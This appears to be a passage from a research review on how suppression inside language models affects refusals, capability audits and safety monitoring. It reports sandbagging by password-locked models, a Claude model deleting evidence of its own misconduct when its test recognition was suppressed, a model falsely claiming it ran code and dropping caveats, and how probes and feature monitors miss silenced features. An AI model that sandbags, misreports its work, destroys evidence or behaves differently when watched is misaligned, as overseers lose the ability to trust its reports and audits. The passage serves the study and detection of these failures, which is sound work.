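Swain and Dutta could stop a refusal more easily than they could bring one back. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar asymmetry under tighter control in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B ordinary questions with two possible answers, A and B. In one version of each prompt they asked for the answer, and in the other they told the model to withhold it and refuse. A simple classifier could read the correct answer from the model's internal state even when the model refused.

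Liu and colleagues then patched activations between the two runs. When they put the answering run's activations into the refusing run at only the last token position in a late layer, the model gave the correct answer every time, though half of the outputs also contained a refusal. The table shows the reverse patch in layer 16, where activations from the refusing run replaced those in the answering run.

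| Positions patched | Correct answers | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 50% | 0% |
| Last two | 17% | 66% |
| Last three | 0% | 84% |
| Last four | 100% | 0% |

Patching one position never produced a refusal. Patching two or three usually did, but adding a fourth undid the effect. Liu and colleagues treat this reversal as interference between positions but do not explain it.

They also report an asymmetry in a simpler measure, based only on whether A or B has the higher logit. After the reverse patch at one position, the correct letter had the higher logit in 50% of cases. This is weaker evidence, because the figure was also 50% in the refusing run itself, so a patch that copied that run perfectly would have given the same result.

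Next, they averaged the difference between the refusing and answering runs to get a single direction, and added it to the answering run:

edited state = answering state + λ · average difference

At λ = 0.5 in layer 16, correct answers fell from 100% to 0%, but the model did not reliably refuse. Explicit refusals reached 84% only at λ = 2, twice the average difference between the runs.

Lowering the score of "A" doesn't determine what the model writes instead. The withheld answer already has excitatory input, so removing the inhibition is enough to release it. A refusal needs excitatory input of its own, and usually several words in the right order. So if changing one feature fails to restore a refusal, that is weak evidence that suppression played no part in stopping it.

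A control experiment suggests that not every instruction produces the asymmetry. When the second prompt told the model to give the wrong letter, patching one position worked both ways. The asymmetry also appeared in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, but the effects of adding or removing the average direction varied. In Gemma 4, removing it made the model answer, but adding it didn't make the model refuse. In two larger Qwen models, neither had any effect in the layers tested, even though the difference between the runs was concentrated in one direction. These refusals followed an explicit instruction to withhold a harmless answer, so refusals of harmful requests may work differently.

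### When a model says a forbidden word

Competition between suppression and drive is easier to measure when the output is a single word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is", with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

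In that high-probability group, the instruction lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when the model obeyed and by 0.19 when it didn't. Some of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word that the model says must still be likely. The direct contributions of the last layer help to show where the two outcomes diverged:

| Last layer, high-probability group | Obeyed | Disobeyed |
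|---|---|---|
| Attention | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| MLP | +9.7 | +12.4 |

Attention pushed against the word and the MLP pushed for it. Without the instruction, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. The MLP accounts for most of the gap between the outcomes, 2.8 logits compared with 0.4 for attention. A search for negative contributions would find the attention layer but miss the larger effect, the MLP's weaker push for the word.

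Rana then replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from the run without the instruction, one layer at a time. Up to layer 17, this had almost no effect. When the model had obeyed, the patch raised the word's probability by at most 0.07 through layer 25, but by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27, the last. The 0.38 is the difference between the two runs, because patching the last layer replaces the whole output. The small effects through layer 25 show that the last layers could still suppress the word after the patch, so most of the suppression happens there.

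When the model had produced the forbidden word, the patch lowered that word's probability, by up to 0.15 at layer 24. In these cases, the instruction had on average made the word more likely, and the increase was already present several layers before the last one. Replacing the attention output of any single layer had much smaller effects, so the patching doesn't identify a single responsible component.

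In 40% of the failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough, which resembles outvoting. In 33%, it lowered the probability by 0.1 or less, as if the suppression had barely started. In the remaining 27%, it raised the probability, perhaps because naming the word made it more prominent. The probability also rose in 13% of successes, so a rise makes failure more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

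The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this difference in attention is a poor explanation for the failures.

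## Safety audits and suppressed abilities

Before releasing a model, developers and outside testers check whether it can do dangerous things and whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. Suppression can make both checks unreliable. Something may suppress a dangerous ability during the test, or the model's recognition that it is being tested may suppress a tendency to misbehave. A safeguard may also work in testing but fail in use because a feature that nobody examined switches it off. In all three cases, an important unit is inactive during the audit, so a list of active features or positive contributions would omit it.

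Nobody knows how common such cases are in released models. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers created the underperformance themselves, so they knew what an audit should find.

### Adding noise to find a withheld ability

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to detect it without knowing how the model does it. The method is to add random numbers to the model's weights and check whether its score rises. This noise should rarely help a model that is already performing as well as it can. But if one part of the network is suppressing an ability, the noise will sometimes disrupt that part and leave enough of the ability intact for the score to rise.

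This takes some luck, so the test needs several attempts. Suppose that one attempt disables the inhibitor with a probability of 0.3 and the ability with a probability of 0.2, independently. The chance of disabling only the inhibitor is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that this happens at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. Tice and colleagues ran five trials, each with 100 strengths of noise, and calculated

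improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

They produced sandbagging in three ways. Some models were told to answer wrongly. Others were password-locked, meaning they had been fine-tuned to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. In the third setting, nobody asked the model to do badly, but it came across a note stating that its developers would not deploy it if it scored too well. The table gives some of the results.

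| Model and test | Reason for holding back | Ratio at full effort | Ratio when holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3 medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, word problems | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, word problems | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

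The ratio tends to be slightly above 1 even at full effort, partly because it uses the best of hundreds of scores. A simple classifier using only the ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training data.

Mistral Large solved two-thirds of 30 problems after reading the note, and two noisy versions of it solved all 30. Without noise, the model wrote in its wrong answers that a correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. The two noisy versions didn't mention the note's incentive, so the noise may have made the model overlook the note. The test revealed the ability even if the noise only removed the trigger for holding back and left the mechanism untouched.

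Tice and colleagues warned that noise might work less well on harder tests, because it could destroy a fragile ability before disrupting whatever is suppressing it.

### An audit of five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried several detection methods in a more demanding exercise. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five language models, and a second team, the auditors, had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, a computer-security task and tic-tac-toe.

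Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests and Oak only on the security exercise. The other three models were benign, though two had quirks such as overusing double negatives. The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They then had another 80 person-hours when they could also train the models. The table shows the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

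| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their success with Oak was partly luck, because they were more suspicious of its reasoning score (92%), where it was not sandbagging, than of its security score (75%). Yew was a copy of a small model that the auditors knew to be benign, with extra layers that did nothing. They distrusted it because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. The rules rewarded extreme probabilities, so the auditors were probably less certain than the table suggests.

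Developers still use transcript reading, although it failed to detect sandbagging in Cedar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a check of 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. A grader model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This result makes clumsy sandbagging unlikely, but Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious either. Such a check might therefore miss sandbagging in a model like Mythos, but this is an inference from Cedar, and nothing in the card suggests that it happened.

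### What the internal signals showed

The auditors also used deception probes, simple classifiers that they trained to tell from a model's activations whether it was playing an honest or a dishonest character. The probes' scores were elevated on Cedar across many tests, and later analysis showed that they fell when the password was present. This was probably the best evidence available in the first phase, but the auditors didn't trust it enough to act on it. The probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives.

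The probes failed on Oak. Their scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked it, and the same was true of a probe that the researchers later trained specifically on sandbagging. Oak is therefore a documented case in which methods that look for an active sign of deception missed sandbagging. A model can underperform without producing the sign that a particular probe has learned to detect.

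After the exercise, Taylor and colleagues examined Cedar and Oak with a sparse autoencoder. The most active features during the tests included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have raised suspicion. But the original Llama model that both were made from also had a refusal feature as its most active, even though it refused nothing in these tests.

A feature for acknowledging possible mistakes was more informative. Its activation rose more from ordinary chats to tests in Cedar than in the original model or in Cedar with its password. This difference appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the feature's unusually low activation on ordinary chats in Cedar. The feature wasn't among Cedar's most active, so an auditor who read the list of top features would have missed it. An auditor of a real model would also have no unlocked version for comparison.

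The original model's list also contained more features for step-by-step mathematics and logic than the lists for Cedar and Oak. We would expect this difference if something were suppressing the ability, but fine-tuning could instead have taught the models a separate way of producing worse answers. The probes and feature lists can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Noise did poorly and training did better

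After learning the answers, Taylor and colleagues also tried adding noise to Cedar and Oak. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but smaller than the spread within either group (0.116 and 0.076). Noise raised Cedar's score by up to a quarter on two of the tests, but it also raised the score when the password was present, often by slightly less.

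Part of the explanation may be that a model has less room to improve when its score is already close to its full ability. A model capable of 70% can improve tenfold from 7%, but only 1.4-fold from 50%. Oak's password raised its security score by just 13 percentage points, so noise could recover little. The result also fits the warning from Tice and colleagues, because the tests were harder than most of the earlier ones.

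Training worked better. For each test, the auditors took one correct solution from a stronger model and repeatedly trained the audited model on it. A single example can't teach much, so a large improvement suggests that the ability was already there. Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked, so the auditors changed their minds about it. They ran out of time to train Oak on the security exercise. When the researchers did this later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

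That is nearly three times what Oak's password released, so training can reveal a withheld ability but also exaggerate it. Training also produced false positives. Training on one example raised Baobab's science score by 10 points, and the trusted small model improved by 10 points on part of the reasoning test. Training shows what a model can do with a little help, but not whether something had been suppressing the ability.

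A training example usually had to match the test to raise a model's score. Training Oak on a reasoning problem raised its reasoning score by 7 points and its security score not at all. But training Cedar on a science question raised its security score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. These results would make sense if one mechanism suppressed Cedar's abilities on every task while Oak's acted on a single kind of task, but nobody traced either mechanism. Training the models to stop refusing requests, which had revealed hidden abilities in earlier studies, raised neither model's scores.

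These results come from one team of auditors and a few models that others had deliberately trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms strategically, without having been trained to, might resist training more. They recommend training models on the test itself to remove possible sandbagging, even when auditors can't tell whether there was any.

Developers can also hold back a model's abilities themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would alter queries and steer the model to avoid helping with frontier AI development, without telling the user. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours after heavy criticism, and users can now see when a weaker model takes over. An outside tester who triggered the original safeguard could have underestimated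 the model's abilities without knowing the safeguard was active.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often generated comments during safety tests that it seemed to be being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, found low rates of deception but couldn't rule out that these rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

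Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested and measured whether it misbehaved more. In the terms of the three-unit network, this representation is the inhibitor B, misbehaviour is the output Y, and the researchers' intervention takes the place of S. If suppressing the representation increases misbehaviour, the increase is disinhibition.

B is active during a test, so an audit that reads active features can find it. Such an audit doesn't show what B is suppressing, so researchers have to intervene to find out. As in the three-unit network, silencing B increases a behaviour only if something else is driving it, so nothing will change if the model has no tendency to misbehave in that scenario. A lack of change is reassuring but ambiguous, because another inhibitor could still be suppressing the behaviour.

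The researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested by pushing its internal state away from certain directions. Some were sparse autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content. Others were differences between the model's states on contrasting sentences, such as a description of a test and a description of a conversation with a user. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives results for three sets of scenarios. In the honeypot scenarios, the model has a tempting opportunity to do something wrong.

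| | Honeypots | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that mentioned a test | Over 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Misaligned actions, normally | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Up to 8–9% | Up to a few percent | 0% |
| Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 | About 11% | Over 40% | Not given |

The honeypot set had 100 prompts and the sabotage set 50, so "a few percent" means one or a few responses. Most directions raised the rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots to only 1% to 5%, or not at all.

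In one honeypot, the model could delete files that revealed its own misconduct. It normally refused, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed an activation direction that represents being tested. The original refusal didn't mention a test, so if recognizing the test contributed to the refusal, reading the model's text would not have revealed it.

In a version of the model from before the end of training, suppressing the recognition raised misaligned actions by more, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement over training probably came from recognising tests and some did not. It adds that the effect doesn't require strategic deception, since recognising a test might simply make a model's ethical principles more salient.

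### Did the intervention create the misbehaviour?

A strong push on a model's internal state could damage its judgement and make it misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. The researchers excluded incoherent responses and, as a control, pushed along ten random features by the same amount. These pushes produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so an arbitrary push of that size isn't enough to cause them.

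This control doesn't fully answer the objection, because the random features also reduced talk of testing by less and so may have disturbed the model less overall. A stricter control would use directions that are unrelated to tests but change the model's responses just as much. When the model deleted the files, it didn't reason about whether it should, which is unusual for its natural misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that the push may have led the model to take every available action without deep thought, or may have impaired its reasoning.

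The directions might also represent more than the recognition of a test. If one of them were partly a direction for ethical behaviour, suppressing it would cause misbehaviour directly. The contrasting sentences don't mention good or bad conduct, and the features don't appear to represent ethics, so Anthropic thinks this is less likely but can't exclude it. Pushing away from a direction by a fixed amount can also do more than remove the recognition. It may make the model unusually confident that the situation is real, which might rarely happen in ordinary use.

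Evidence gathered without any intervention helps answer all of these objections. Anthropic collected 1,000 honeypot responses from the earlier version and looked only at those that didn't mention a test. The test-related features predicted misaligned responses only slightly better than chance. They probably help prevent misbehaviour even without intervention, but they explain little of the variation between responses.

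*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are under evaluation. Such models would allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare their behaviour after steering with their true behaviour outside tests.

### Tests of more recent models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested again increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Two months later, Anthropic reported that tests and real use seemed largely distinguishable in Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

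Recognition of tests has since become more common. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge model found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the recognition made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An inhibition test is designed to measure the direction and size of that effect.

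A simpler experiment takes the opposite approach and tells the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take an improper shortcut. Starting the prompt with one sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but lowered Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

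In the three-unit network, this corresponds to switching B on, which makes Y fall. Adding the sentence can't damage the model as steering might, but it could also act as a hint to behave well. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. Even so, a drop that large suggests that an audit of Fable 5.2 could underestimate some kinds of misbehaviour if the model recognises the audit.

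### Safeguards that work during the audit

When an auditor sends a harmful request and the model refuses, the safeguard's features are active, but anything that could suppress them may be inactive. A list of active features would then show a working safeguard and nothing that could suppress it.

Researchers have documented related misses, though not in a routine audit. Attribution graphs of a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't explain why the model's refusal features stayed inactive. A skin-lesion classifier still relied on the absence of a coloured patch after a correction that appeared to work. Swain and Dutta showed that strengthening a refusal feature's suppressors can make a model comply. These results suggest that an unexamined feature could switch off a safeguard in a released model during ordinary use, but they don't demonstrate it.

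Large-scale monitoring has a similar limitation. *Section 4b* describes an automated system that flagged Mythos Preview training transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking were in the top 1% of their activations. This is a sensible way to find misbehaviour as it happens. But a monitored feature that another feature had silenced would have a low activation, so it would not cause the transcript to be flagged.

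### Tools that turn activity into text

Some newer tools describe a model's internal state in words. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which writes an explanation of the activation at one token. Another Claude model then read transcripts with this tool and looked for places where the internal state didn't match the text.

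In one case, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one strategy had won decisively in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The tool's explanation at that point was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". In other transcripts, the model left out a caveat that it internally represented as important.

The tool can therefore reveal something missing from a model's output if it is still present inside the model. A feature that other features have silenced is harder to report. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the suppressed "can't answer" feature had a total input of −2, but a feature that received no excitatory input could have the same total.

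A text tool may still do better than a list of active features, because the activation it reads can contain traces of both the drive and the suppressors. To report that a refusal was being suppressed, the tool would have to connect the two, and that connection depends on weights elsewhere in the network. The published examples from Mythos 5.1 don't test this, because nobody had planted a silenced feature.

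For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mostly used the tool on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. If recognising a test had suppressed misbehaviour, the transcript would probably have looked fine, and Anthropic would not have used the tool on it. On the scoring scale for Mythos 5.2, as cheema quotes it, the lowest score means that a state is absent from the tool's explanations, so a state that never arose would get the same score as one that had been suppressed.

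Taylor and colleagues have released both Cedar and Oak, so researchers can use these models to test whether text tools can detect a withheld ability. They could apply a text tool to each model with and without its password and check whether the tool's explanations mention an ability the model isn't using. They would also need to run the tool on the benign models to see how often it reports a withheld ability that doesn't exist.
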